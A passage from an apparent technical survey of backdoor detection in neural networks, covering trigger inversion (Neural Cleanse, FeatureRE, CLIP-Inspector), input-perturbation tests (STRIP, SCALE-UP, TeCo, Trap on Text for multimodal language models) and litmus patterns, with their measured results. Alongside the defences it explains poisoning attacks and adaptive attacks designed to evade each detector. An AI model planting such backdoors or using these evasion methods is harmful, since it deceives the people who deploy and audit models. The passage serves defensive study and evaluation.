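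The mismatch matters for repair. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to Trojan Square's recovered trigger, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Briefly retraining each model on correctly labeled pictures that carried the recovered trigger worked better, cutting the planted trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models. For the Trojan Attack models, retraining on clean pictures did nearly as well (10.9% and 0%), so the recovered trigger added little there. In the BadNets models, the same clean retraining left the attack success rate above 93%.

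The search took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total, for YouTube Face, and up to 17 days for the Trojan Attack models. To save time, Wang and colleagues first stopped each search after about ten rounds. They then ran the full search only on the 100 labels with the smallest triggers and on 100 random others, which helped them estimate normal trigger sizes. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and barely changed the target label's index.

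### Harder cases and the remedies for them

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. Replacing the white square with random coloured noise did not help the attacker, but enlarging it did. On traffic signs, once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the trigger recovered for the backdoored label was as large as those for other labels, so the model passed as clean. The largest trigger the method can catch depends on how hard the other labels are to reach. On YouTube Face, which has many labels that are hard to reach, it caught triggers covering up to 39% of the picture, but on MNIST only up to 18%. They offered no remedy, but noted that people notice large triggers more easily.

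An attacker can also plant separate backdoors for many labels, which can defeat the outlier test because it assumes that most labels are normal. In the invented example, if five of the ten labels have triggers of size 15 and the other five have sizes from 100 to 120, the median drops to 57.5 and the index of the small ones to about 0.7, so the test misses them. In practice the test failed with a smaller share of backdoored labels, handling at most 3 of the 10 MNIST labels and 8 of the 43 traffic signs. The searches still recovered every trigger, so a cautious tester can inspect the recovered patterns directly or retrain the model against all of them. With backdoors on all 43 traffic signs, this retraining cut the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

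When a model has several triggers for the same label, each search finds only one. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, each making the model predict the same traffic sign, and needed three rounds of searching and retraining to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, still lists this case among the weaknesses of trigger inversion. Childress and colleagues add to these weaknesses composite triggers, which work only when several parts are present at once.

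The tester can look for source-specific triggers by searching each pair of labels separately, using only pictures with the first label and looking for a trigger that makes the model assign them the second. This found a backdoor that turned one MNIST digit into another. But ten labels make 90 pairs, and YouTube Face's 1,283 labels make 1.6 million. Searching all 1.6 million at 14.6 seconds each would take one graphics card about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggested a divide-and-conquer search, whose computing time would grow much more slowly with the number of labels, but did not test it.

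### Triggers that nobody planted

A more basic problem is that clean models can have small triggers too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models shared online and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, made the model give the same label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures. The planted trigger they show for comparison is five times as large. They attribute natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data, and found that further training could remove them while lowering accuracy by less than 2%.

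Lukas and Kerschbaum give an example of how this misleads Neural Cleanse. In a CIFAR-10 model, the search returned a near-perfect trigger for "airplane", a label without a backdoor. The trigger worked because it looked like an aeroplane. Other natural triggers, called universal adversarial perturbations, don't look like anything in particular. Each is a single pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most pictures, and networks without backdoors have them too. Neural Cleanse minimises the same loss as an attacker looking for such a pattern, so it often finds one.

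A small trigger therefore shows that somebody could exploit the model, but not that anybody tampered with it. That may be reason enough for a customer to reject or retrain the model rather than put it in a car, but it is poor evidence for accusing the supplier. Natural triggers can also cause the outlier test to miss a planted trigger, which no longer stands out if several labels have small natural ones.

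To separate the two kinds, Lukas and Kerschbaum first apply their repair method to a copy of the suspect model. It shifts the model's internal representation of clean pictures while keeping its weights close to the originals. Next, for each label $t$, they search for a trigger that fools the original model $f$ but not the repaired one $f_{\text{rep}}$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(t,f(x')\big)+\ell\big(y,f_{\text{rep}}(x')\big)\Big]$$

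where $y$ is the correct label of $x$ and $x'$ is the picture with the candidate trigger added. A pattern that looks like an aeroplane fools both models, so the second term penalises it. A planted trigger should fool only the original. This calibrated search has no size penalty, so it can also detect some triggers that spread over the whole picture, such as faint reflections.

The calibrated search beat Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images tried, but its results on CIFAR-10 were modest. With five poisoned images, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the search detected it with an AUC of only 0.56. With 20, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the AUC was 0.80. On ImageNet, with only three models per setting, the AUC was 0.95 or more for four of six attacks. It was 0.63 for an attack based on image warping and 0.55 for one based on adversarially designed triggers.

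The calibration works only if the repair removes the backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum built an attack that exploits this by concentrating the backdoor in a random subset of the weights. After repair, the backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time, and the detector's AUC was at most 0.66. The attack requires control of the training.

### Triggers that change the whole picture

A mask penalty suits stickers but not triggers such as an Instagram-style filter or a slight warping of the image, which change nearly every pixel. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) presented FeatureRE, a method that moves the constraint from the picture to the network's internal features.

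FeatureRE splits the classifier in two at its last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns a picture into a list of feature values, and the second, $B$, turns those values into a label. The method is based on the observation that in backdoored models, pictures with the trigger have nearly the same values on a small group of neurons, whatever else they show. Points that agree on some coordinates and vary freely on the rest lie on a flat surface, or hyperplane. FeatureRE searches for this hyperplane together with an image transformation that moves the pictures' feature values onto it.

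A small image-to-image network $F$ plays the part of the trigger, and a mask $m$ selects features instead of pixels. For each candidate label $y_t$, the search minimises

$$\ell\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot a+m\odot\bar a\big),\,y_t\Big)$$

where $a$ holds the features of an ordinary picture and $\bar a$ the average features of pictures that $F$ has transformed. Three constraints keep the answer realistic. $F$ must leave the picture looking similar, the selected features must hardly vary between transformed pictures, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. If swapping in those features produces $y_t$ more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE flags the model. FeatureRE reads internal activations, but it uses them to construct a trigger, so it differs from an activation classifier.

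Wang, Mei and colleagues compared it with four older inversion methods on 40 CIFAR-10 models per attack, half of them clean, so guessing would score 50%. They gave every method ten clean pictures per label.

| Trigger | Four older methods | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93–100% | 98% |
| Filter | 50–83% | 93% |
| Warping | 50–78% | 93% |
| Pattern that varies with the picture | 50–58% | 95% |

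They also trained backdoored models to break the hyperplane, by penalising any separation between trigger features and ordinary ones. FeatureRE's accuracy on these models fell to 65%. However, the training also lowered the models' accuracy on clean pictures from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

### Searching without the weights

All these searches use gradients, which a tester with black-box access cannot compute but can estimate. She changes a candidate trigger slightly in many random directions and records how the model's confidence in the target label changes. The average of the directions, weighted by those changes, points roughly the same way as the gradient. *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes B3D, a method that uses this kind of estimate to run a search much like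 Neural Cleanse's. Dong and colleagues report that it worked on hundreds of models across several datasets. However, B3D needs the model's confidence scores, and many deployed systems return only a label.

Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, deal with the label-only case. A label shows the effect of a small change only when the picture is already near the boundary between two labels, and a search for a universal trigger rarely keeps all its pictures there. They therefore replaced the trigger search with an easier problem, in which the tester looks, for each picture, for a pattern to *add*, as in an ordinary adversarial example, that pushes the picture towards the label under test. They proved that the loss in this easier problem, plus a term proportional to the number of changed pixels, is an upper bound on the loss in the original one.

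In a backdoored model, the added pattern tends to concentrate on the few pixels where the trigger would go. Guo and colleagues proved a version of this for linear and kernel models, but they have only experimental evidence for deep networks. In one experiment, the peak of the pattern for the target label lay within the clean range 47% of the time, so a single picture often fails to reveal the backdoor. If the pictures were independent, the probability that all six peaks from six pictures would lie within the clean range is $0.47^6$, or about 1%. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak over many pictures for each label and applies the median-deviation test to those peaks with a threshold of 4.

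Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on three image datasets, with 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each. It correctly identified at least 86.7% of the backdoored models for every type of attack and 95.4% to 99.2% of the clean ones, about as well as Neural Cleanse did with full access to the models. AEVA shares Neural Cleanse's weaknesses. It missed triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and its accuracy fell to 78% as they added target labels to CIFAR-10 models.

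*DeBackdoor* (2025) uses simulated annealing instead of gradients. The search makes random changes to a candidate trigger and keeps those that help. Early on it also accepts some that don't, so it is less likely to get stuck on a trigger that no small change improves. The method needs only queries to the model and a little clean data. Its tests covered eight attacks, five network architectures and five datasets, and Childress and colleagues describe its accuracy as near perfect.

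### Inversion methods since late 2025

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, address natural triggers without repairing the model first. A search for a trigger for the label "airplane" can succeed by drawing an aeroplane. To discourage this, they use ten clean pictures per label to learn which internal features the model uses to recognise each class. They then penalise candidate triggers that produce features pointing the same way as those of the class under test.

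A linear classifier shows why this should help. Its weights for a clean label are a combination of that label's own training examples, so a search restricted to directions orthogonal to those examples can't reach a score above zero. The weights for the target label also include a contribution from the poisoned examples. Part of that contribution lies in the allowed directions, so only the target label has a score above zero. In a deep network the separation is less clean, and a penalty replaces the strict rule.

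Yang and colleagues added the penalty, abbreviated CSO, to the existing detectors Neural Cleanse and MMBD. MMBD starts from random noise instead of real pictures and looks for the input with the largest gap between one label's score and the next-highest score. They made detection hard by poisoning as little data as each attack allowed. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. For a backdoored model, a verdict counts as correct only if it names the right target label.

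| Models tested | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, patch, any class | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, warping, any class | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10, patch, one source class | 94 | 90 | 66 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, same, with correctly labelled decoys | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 10 | 28 | 78 | 88 |
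| TinyImageNet, patch, any class | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 |

Neural Cleanse found every patch backdoor on TinyImageNet, but it also raised an alarm on nine in ten clean models, so a user would learn almost nothing from an alarm. With CSO, it still raised false alarms on about seven in ten. MMBD with CSO is the best detector in the study overall, although each percentage comes from only ten models, with five runs on each.

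The decoys in the fifth row are part of Yang and colleagues' own attack. A backdoor meant for one source class usually works on other classes too, which helps detectors that assume the trigger works on every class. To prevent this, the attacker also puts the trigger on some pictures from other classes but leaves their labels correct. These decoys teach the model to ignore the trigger in those classes. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed only as many decoys as mislabelled pictures, each 0.1% of the training data, and it made backdoors much harder to find for all the detectors in the table.

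Older results also look weaker under these conditions. *UNICORN* (2023) extended inversion to patches, filters, warping and several other trigger types, and its recovered triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average. Because natural triggers also work well, this figure measures how well the optimisation works but is little evidence that UNICORN can detect backdoors. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, UNICORN correctly identified only 52% of clean CIFAR-10 models. It detected 54% of the patch backdoors when the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the data, compared with 95% in its original tests, where the attacker poisoned 5%. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the same penalty to language models, where the search is over words.

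Other work applies inversion to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Companies often adapt CLIP to their own labels by prompt tuning, which freezes the large model and trains only a small network that adjusts the description to each picture. An attacker can hide a backdoor in the small network and trigger it with faint noise over the whole picture. Neural Cleanse's size penalty hinders the search for this kind of trigger, because it pushes the search towards a few extreme pixels.

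Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, limit the strength of the change instead of its area. No pixel value may move by more than 4 out of 255. For each label $c$, the search looks for the noise $\delta$ that maximises the average of

$$l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}\,l_{c'}(x+\delta)$$

where $l_c$ is the model's score for label $c$. In other words, it widens the lead of $c$ over its strongest rival. The pictures $x$ can be any 1,000 photographs without labels, and they need not show anything the model was trained on. Since every candidate has the same strength limit, size cannot reveal the target label. CLIP-Inspector compares how often each candidate works and how easily the search found it, and flags a label that lies more than two standard deviations above the average.

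CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. The AUC is more informative than the accuracy because 40 of the 50 models had backdoors, so a detector that flagged every model would have been right on 40. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and a more recent inversion method had 0.687. CLIP-Inspector missed two backdoors and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models. All three errors involved hard tasks with similar-looking classes, such as telling aircraft types apart. CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 labels in less than an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours.

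The test conditions favoured CLIP-Inspector in two ways. Jindal and colleagues included the target label among the 50 candidates, and they used the same strength limit as the main attack. But the method also did well on other kinds of attack, detecting eight of ten warping backdoors. They have not tested it on triggers that carry meaning, such as a particular object in the scene.

Jindal and colleagues tried to build a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger, a possibility discussed in the theory section, by training the model to give correct answers whenever the noise pattern was slightly off. The exact trigger's success rate fell from 98% to 64%. The recovered triggers also worked about 20% less often, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors. This was a single attempt by the designers of the defence, but it suggests that ordinary training does not easily produce the all-or-nothing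 triggers of the cryptographic constructions.

The recovered noise was also close enough to the real trigger to help repair the model. A few steps of retraining on correctly labeled pictures containing the noise cut the average attack success rate from 84% to 6%, with no loss of accuracy. *InverTune* (2025) likewise uses recovered triggers to remove backdoors from CLIP-type models, and its search typically converges within a few hundred steps.

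## Experiments on image classifiers: disturbing each input and measuring the answers

Trigger inversion is done before the model is deployed, whereas STRIP, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, runs while the model is in use. STRIP heavily distorts each incoming image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The tester doesn't have to find the trigger, because an image used in an attack already contains it.

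### How STRIP works

When a picture arrives, STRIP goes through these steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the picture.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean picture, drawn at random from a set that the tester trusts.
3. Run the classifier on all $N$ blends and record the probability it gives to each label.
4. Calculate the entropy of each of the $N$ predictions and take the average.
5. Flag the picture if the average is below a threshold.

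Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoored digit classifier that labels any digit a 7 when a small white square is in the corner. When they blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the classifier's answers varied. When the 8 carried the square, the answer was 7 for all four blends.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the classifier has $M$ labels and gives label $i$ the probability $y_i$, the entropy of its prediction for blend $n$, in bits, is

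$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

Suppose the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The entropy is $0.99\times 0.0145 + 0.01\times 6.64$, or about 0.08 bits. If it splits its probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three labels, the entropy is $0.5 + 0.52 + 0.46$, or about 1.49 bits. With ten labels, the entropy is highest when all ten are equally likely, at 3.32 bits.

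This formula measures how uncertain the classifier is about each blend, not whether its answers differ between blends. A classifier that answered 5, 3, 0 and 7 with complete confidence would have an average entropy of zero, as would one that answered 7 every time with the same confidence. STRIP depends on classifiers usually being uncertain how to label a blend of two pictures.

The tester has no triggered pictures, so she sets the threshold from clean ones. She runs them through the same procedure, fits a normal curve to their average entropies and picks the value below which 1% of clean pictures should fall. For one of the digit classifiers, the mean was 0.196 bits and the standard deviation 0.074, so the threshold is about $0.196 - 2.33\times 0.074 = 0.024$. Gao and colleagues used 0.026. The normal curve is only an approximation, and for a false positive rate of 0.05% it gives a negative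 threshold. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would then flag nothing.

### What the 2019 tests found

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures and $N=100$. The table shows the results with the threshold set for 1% false positives.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean entropy of clean pictures | Threshold | Missed triggers |
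|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart covering the picture | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that fewer than 1% of triggers are missed in every case, but the figure for the MNIST square is 1.85%, or 37 of the 2,000 pictures. The claim holds only for the average, which they give as 0.46%. To miss fewer than 1% of the squares, the tester would have to accept 3% false positives. On MNIST, there is little room for a threshold between clean and triggered pictures, because the classifier is fairly confident even about blends of clean digits.

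Zero misses in 2,000 pictures is strong evidence, but only about that trigger in that model. By the $3/R$ rule from the theory section, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Some misses also do no harm. In one CIFAR-10 test, most of the triggered pictures that STRIP let through did not produce the target label.

STRIP also worked against several backdoors that defeat Neural Cleanse. One trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image. STRIP separated the triggered pictures from the clean ones without error, but the gap was narrow. The lowest entropy of a clean picture was 0.0035, and the highest of a triggered one was 0.0024. Gao and colleagues then gave one classifier ten triggers, one for each label. With the threshold set for 0.5% false positives, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered pictures for any label. Trigger size and the number of target labels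 affect STRIP less because it never compares labels with each other.

In a moving car, the check also has to be fast. On a traffic-sign classifier, ten blends were enough to separate clean from triggered pictures completely. Making the blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025 milliseconds, while an ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds. The check therefore takes 1.32 times as long as the prediction, and running one after the other takes about 2.3 times as long as predicting alone. To choose the number of blends, $N$, a tester can increase it until the spread of the clean entropies stops changing, which requires no triggered pictures.

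Gao and colleagues found that STRIP worked better on an eight-layer network than on a two-layer one. That trend did not continue in a later test on the deeper ResNet-18. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found that STRIP caught at most 16% of triggered pictures on that network.

### What STRIP cannot do

STRIP cannot show that a model is free of backdoors before it is used. It detects triggers in inputs, so it gives no warning until the first attack, when somebody shows the car a sign with the yellow sticker.

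STRIP also relies on the trigger being input-agnostic, meaning that it works on any picture. A sticker with this property still works when a picture of a stop sign is blended with one of a yield sign. But if the attacker trained the backdoor to activate only when both the sticker and a stop sign are present, the blend may not activate it, because it is only partly a stop sign. The classifier's predictions would then be as uncertain as they are for a clean picture.

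Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 with a trigger meant to turn seven of the ten classes into "horse". The trigger worked on 98.2% of pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered pictures still had different distributions, but a tester would have needed some triggered pictures to set a reliable threshold. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP is ineffective against such backdoors. Their test was also fairly easy for STRIP, since about 70% of randomly chosen blending pictures come from classes on which the trigger works. If the trigger worked only on stop signs, far fewer blending pictures would be suitable.

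An attacker who knows about STRIP can train against it. Gao and colleagues blended triggered pictures, gave each blend a random label and added the blends to the training data to make the model unsure about them. The attack success rate stayed at 99.95%, and the entropies of clean and triggered pictures became similar. But the clean entropies also rose above 3 bits, which is close to the maximum, while about 1 bit is normal for this kind of classifier. A tester would notice this when setting the threshold. The experiment does not rule out a subtler attack that might aim for ordinary entropies instead of random answers.

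### Brightening and corrupting the picture

STRIP needs the classifier's probabilities and a set of clean images. Two methods from 2023 need only the predicted label and can work without clean images.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five brighter copies of each picture by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum. Most of the picture bleaches out, but a pure yellow sticker, with red and green at their maximum and blue at zero, doesn't change. The score is the share of the five copies that keep the original label, and a high score is suspicious. Clean pictures from some classes also tend to keep their labels, so a second version uses 100 clean pictures per class to correct for this.

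Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why triggered pictures keep their label, but it treats the network as a much simpler kind of model. It also applies as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones, and real attackers poison far less. The experiments are better evidence. Against BadNets, SCALE-UP had an AUC above 0.95 on pictures that successfully triggered the backdoor, even when the attacker had poisoned only 0.4% of the training data.

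*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes TeCo, which damages each picture in 15 ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, TeCo records the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. With only five kinds of damage, for example, a clean picture might give 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a triggered one might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

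TeCo and STRIP both fit the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut, although they seem to contradict each other because TeCo treats unevenness as suspicious and STRIP treats stability as suspicious. The backdoor works until the damage makes the trigger unrecognisable, then fails abruptly. A clean picture contains many clues to its label, and most kinds of damage degrade them at a similar rate.

Both papers compared their method with STRIP on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC for three kinds of trigger.

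| Trigger | STRIP, tested by Guo and colleagues | SCALE-UP | STRIP, tested by Liu and colleagues | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.911 |
| Warping of the whole picture | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.395 | 0.915 |
| Invisible pattern that varies with the picture | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.868 |

The SCALE-UP figures are for the version that uses no clean pictures. STRIP was no better than guessing on the last two triggers, probably because blending disrupts a subtle pattern spread over the whole picture. An AUC well below 0.5 means the triggered pictures had *higher* entropy than the clean ones. STRIP's results also depended on the network. On another attack whose trigger varies with the picture, its AUC was 0.283 on the CIFAR-10 network above and 0.944 on a large transformer trained on ImageNet pictures.

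TeCo's average AUC over five datasets and seven attacks was 0.943. However, a tester with no examples for choosing a threshold has to fix one in advance, and with a threshold of 1, only about 79% of TeCo's verdicts were correct. TeCo also takes a lot of computation, since it may have to corrupt and classify each image 75 times.

Attackers can train models to evade either method, though doing so can weaken the backdoor or reduce clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored model to label triggered pictures correctly when they were brightened, which cut SCALE-UP's AUC to 0.467. A little random noise on the input usually stopped the resulting backdoor from working. Liu and colleagues trained models to respond to image damage in the same way with and without the trigger. For a patch trigger, this lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 74% or less. For the invisible pattern, one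 version cut TeCo's AUC from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack still succeeded 92% of the time and clean accuracy fell by only three points. The same attack failed to evade TeCo on two other datasets, but an attacker can try several versions and release the one that works.

A tester with white-box access can change the model's weights instead of the picture. *IBD-PSC* (2024) multiplies the weights in some layers by a constant and checks whether the model stays confident in its original answer. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was close to 1 for three attacks, including warping, once the constant reached about 1.5.

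### Object detectors and large vision models

A car's camera usually feeds an object detector, which finds and labels many objects in one picture. An attacker can make such a detector report a person who isn't there or miss one who is. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) blend different faint backgrounds into the picture, one at a time, such as a scene where cars never appear. Detectors use the surroundings as a clue, so their confidence in a real object varies with the background, while their confidence in a false object produced by a trigger hardly changes.

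Real stop signs look as suspicious as a trigger in this test, because they all have the same shape and colour and a detector recognises them in any surroundings. Zhang and colleagues therefore ignore a stable object if it closely resembles a reference picture of its class. This should stop the test from flagging real stop signs, but the tester needs reference pictures for every class the detector recognises.

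When a backdoor makes an object detector miss an object, that object has no confidence score to measure. Zhang and colleagues instead add small foreground objects to the picture and look for unstable results, because a trigger that hides one object also disturbs how the detector processes the area around it. Their method, TRACE, needs no weights or training data, and they report an AUC about 30% better than earlier methods across seven attacks. For triggers that work only from certain positions or angles, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends comparing detections across scales and successive video frames.

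The same idea works for diffusion models, which generate images. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the model's input and checks whether it keeps producing the same image. A clean model's output should change with the noise, but a triggered backdoor keeps returning the attacker's image.

Many newer systems start with a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which other models then use. Users often download the encoder, and it outputs no labels for a test to compare. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the picture into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order. The embedding of a clean picture changes gradually, but the embedding of a picture with a trigger barely changes at first and then jumps when the trigger stops working. BackdoorIDS clusters the embeddings, using a distance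 limit based on how close together the first five are, and flags the picture if there is more than one cluster. It uses only the first three quarters of the sequence because even a clean picture's embedding jumps when little of the picture is left.

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), from the same research group, compared several of these methods on vision transformers, the type of network behind most current encoders. TeCo wrongly flagged 40% to 62% of clean pictures and SCALE-UP 31% to 65%, depending on the attack. TeCo also took up to 4.3 seconds per picture, far too long for use in a car. BackdoorIDS caught 81% to 96% of triggered pictures in three attacks, with 10% to 17% false positives. It caught only 5% in a fourth attack, where the backdoor was in the classifier attached to the encoder and left the embeddings unchanged.

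These numbers come from a paper that promotes a competing method, DetectViT, so the older methods may not have had their best settings. DetectViT reads which parts of the picture the network attends to, without disturbing the picture, so it inspects internal signals rather than probing the model. Against one attack on CLIP, it caught every triggered picture with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

### Changing the question instead of the picture

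A multimodal language model takes a picture and a question and replies in free text. SCALE-UP and TeCo do not apply because there is no fixed list of labels. But the tester can disturb the text while leaving the picture, and any trigger in it, untouched. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) took this approach with CLIP, varying the descriptions that the model compares with a picture.

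*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach into a defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. In the paper's scenario, an attacker uploads training data in which some pictures carry a trigger and every question about those pictures has the same answer, such as "I can't answer this question." The fine-tuned model answers normally unless a picture contains the trigger, in which case it gives the attacker's sentence whatever the user asks.

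Before building their defence, Rong and colleagues measured how a backdoored model divided its attention between picture and question, and found that it attended more to the picture when the trigger was present. They inferred that the model should then also be insensitive to the question's meaning. Their method, Trap on Text, tests for this by replacing every token of the question with a random token from the model's vocabulary, running the model again on the same picture, and comparing the two replies in two ways.

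First, it checks whether they share a phrase of some minimum length. If they don't, the input passes as clean. If they do, the method compares the model's confidence. At each step $t$ of writing a reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and this distribution $p_t$ has an entropy, calculated as in STRIP. Averaging over a reply $a$ of $T$ tokens gives

$$H(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

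The method flags the input if $|H(a)-H(\tilde a)|$ is below a threshold, where $\tilde a$ is the reply to the gibberish. On clean inputs, gibberish makes the model much less certain, so the difference is large. STRIP flags inputs with low entropy, whereas Trap on Text flags inputs whose entropy changes little. Rong and colleagues describe their method as black-box, but it needs token probabilities as well as the text of the reply.

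The experiments used two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, and two sets of questions about pictures. The trigger was either a patch or a faint pattern over the whole picture, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time. With Trap on Text, the success rate was zero in six of the eight combinations of model, question set and trigger, and at most 0.3% in the other two. Accuracy on clean questions fell by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Three defences that try to remove the trigger from the picture left success rates of 69% to 99.9% and usually lowered accuracy by several points.

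When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, 4.8% of the patch attacks and 1.7% of the pattern attacks got past the defence. Rong and colleagues also tested an attacker who varied the wording of the target answer to make the two replies less likely to share a phrase. This raised the success rate against the defence only to about 4% or 5%.

The other adaptive attack was supposed to need both a visual trigger and the word "banana" in the question. Trap on Text replaces the whole question, which removes "banana", so a backdoor that really needed both parts would stop working, the reply would change, and the defence should pass the input as clean. STRIP has a similar problem with source-specific triggers, where the disturbance removes something that the backdoor needs. In the experiment, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 4.5% for the patch and from 22% to 0.7% for the pattern.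 This test is less informative, though, because the attack worked less than a third of the time even without the defence, and a well-made attack could fare differently.

All the attacks also used a fixed reply or paraphrases of it. An attacker could instead train the model to give a wrong answer that fits the question, such as "three cats" when there are two. The reply to gibberish would then probably be different, so the first check would pass the input. The false alarm rate could also be higher on tasks that call for longer answers. Both sets of questions here call for short answers, which seldom share a long phrase by chance, but two long descriptions of the same picture might well share one.

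Other researchers have applied input disturbance to more than images. STRIP-ViTA extends STRIP to text and audio, and BEAT checks each prompt sent to a language model by measuring how it changes the model's response to a fixed harmful request.

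## Experiments with prepared, random and internal test signals

Neural Cleanse requires a new search for every suspect model, and STRIP can detect a backdoor only when an attacker uses the trigger. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing test signals in advance and giving the same ones to every model. This works if backdoored models respond to the signals differently from clean ones, even when the signals don't contain the trigger.

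### A few patterns tuned on other models

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, described a test that consists of at most ten pictures. The tester first trains hundreds of clean models and hundreds of backdoored ones for the same task. She then tunes the pictures together with a small classifier that reads the models' outputs. For $N$ training models $f_n$, each with a known status $c_n$ (clean or backdoored), and $M$ pictures $z_m$, she minimises

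$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\Big(h\big(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big),\,c_n\Big)+\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}R(z_m)$$

$h$ is the classifier, and $\ell$ is large when $h$ classifies a model wrongly. $R$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pictures smooth. With ten pictures and 43 traffic-sign labels, $h$ receives 430 scores per model. To tune the pictures, the tester needs gradients only from models she trained herself. She runs the suspect model once per picture and needs only its scores.

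Kolouri and colleagues think each tuned picture becomes a collage of many possible triggers. An image network recognises a feature almost wherever it appears, so a backdoored model is likely to react to something in the collage that resembles its trigger.

The test was fairly hard because every backdoor was source-specific, causing inputs from one class to be classified as one other class, and the triggers in the test models differed from those in the training models. The table gives the AUC.

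| Task and network | Ten random pictures | One tuned picture | Ten tuned pictures | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG type | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG type | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG type | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet type | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | not run |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet type | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.92 | not run |

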